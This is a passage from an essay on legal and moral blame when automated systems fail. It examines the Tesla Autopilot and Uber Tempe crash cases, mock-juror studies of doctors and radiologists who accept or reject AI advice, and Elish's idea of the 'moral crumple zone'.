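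Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient towards manufacturers, and proposed regulating manufacturers through federal law instead. The Miami verdict only partly fits their ratings. They rated a human supervisor and a machine driver on separate scales, but if we crudely convert those ratings into shares of blame, the human gets 54% and the machine 46%. The jury gave McGee 67%, but he was speeding and looking for his phone. The same jurors also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which does not seem lenient.

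### Mock jurors and doctors

The medical experiments are more relevant to disagreement with an automated system, because the doctor in them has looked at the patient and formed a view. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how laypeople judge such a doctor in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each of 2,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population, read one of four versions of a story in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then judged whether the doctor's decision was reasonable.

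As Price and colleagues had predicted, when the system recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted its advice. But a doctor who rejected an unusual recommendation and gave standard treatment got no similar protection. Participants seemed to count both customary practice and the system's advice in a doctor's favour, so neither choice was clearly safer when the two conflicted.

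That weakens the worry that liability will push every doctor back to standard care, at least if juries think like these participants. But the participants only read a short scenario, and had no expert witnesses, instructions from a judge or other jurors to argue with.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied radiologists in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They told 1,334 American adults about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a bleed in the brain or a cancer. In some versions the radiologist had used no AI. In others, an AI system had also missed the problem, or had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The shares who thought that the radiologist had failed were roughly:

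| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The middle row shows a medical case in which the system did not flag a danger. The lack of an alert did little to excuse the radiologist, and the difference from using no AI was not significant. That seems right for a radiologist, but it would be unfair to a person expected to take over from an automated system.

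In the bottom row, the radiologist rejected an alert that turned out to be correct. The radiologist's mistake was the same as in the other rows, but here the jurors could see that the system had produced the right answer. Hindsight bias may have made the alert look more convincing to them than it was.

Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist when they were told how often the system made mistakes. In further versions of the brain-bleed story, the share who blamed the radiologist for disagreeing with the AI dropped from 73% to about half when they learned that half of the abnormalities it flagged were false alarms. When they learned instead that the system was wrong in only 1% of the cases it passed as normal, the share who blamed a radiologist for agreeing with it fell to about a third. The effects were smaller for cancer. A lawyer defending the woman in the car should therefore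 want the jury to hear how often her kind of car handles a stationary van correctly.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has the best-known explanation of why the human might get too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though that person had little control over what happened. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France 447, whose pilots received much of the blame.

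The Tempe case fits Elish's argument imperfectly. Vasquez, the safety driver, was convicted of a crime and Uber was never charged, but she was not powerless. She could have looked up, and the NTSB thought this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash. Elish's argument has stronger support in Uber's control over nearly everything that made looking up so important. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking and delayed its own, and it put one person in the car to watch the same streets night after night. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times with the system on. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency, so Uber could have planned for it.

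She deserved some blame, but she alone was held criminally responsible. Much the same is true of Riad, although Tesla did not employ him or choose his route.

The Benavides verdict goes against Elish's claim. The jury blamed the driver more, as she would predict, but it also held the company responsible. Tesla's lawyers argued that McGee alone caused the crash, and the jurors rejected that argument. They had seen evidence about how Tesla designed and promoted Autopilot, which participants in Awad and colleagues' experiment had not. For anyone worried about crumple zones, the main lesson may be that people blame the nearest human most readily when nobody has investigated anyone else's conduct.

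The experiments support a weaker version of the claim, in which the human absorbs some of the blame but not all of it. People blame a machine less when a human shares control of it, and they blame drivers even for crashes they recognise were hard to avoid. But the machine and its maker still received 60 points of blame when they shared control with a human supervisor. The medical studies can't show how people would divide blame between the doctor and the company that sold the software, because participants judged only the doctor.

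Whether a case is criminal or civil seems to matter at least as much as how much control the person had. To convict a driver, a prosecutor has to prove what one person did, and phone records can provide much of the evidence. Convicting a company would mean tracing a fatal design choice through many engineers and managers. An injured person's lawyer has more reason to blame the company, because companies can pay far more than most drivers. Prosecutors and injured people may therefore give quite different accounts of similar crashes, even if no one is trying to protect the technology.

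A fairer test of Elish's idea would be a case in which a court punished a person on standby to take over the driving, even though the law had allowed them to look away and the car had given no alert. No such case seems to have been reported. Few cars whose users may legally look away have reached the roads, and in Britain the user-in-charge's immunity is meant to prevent such a punishment.
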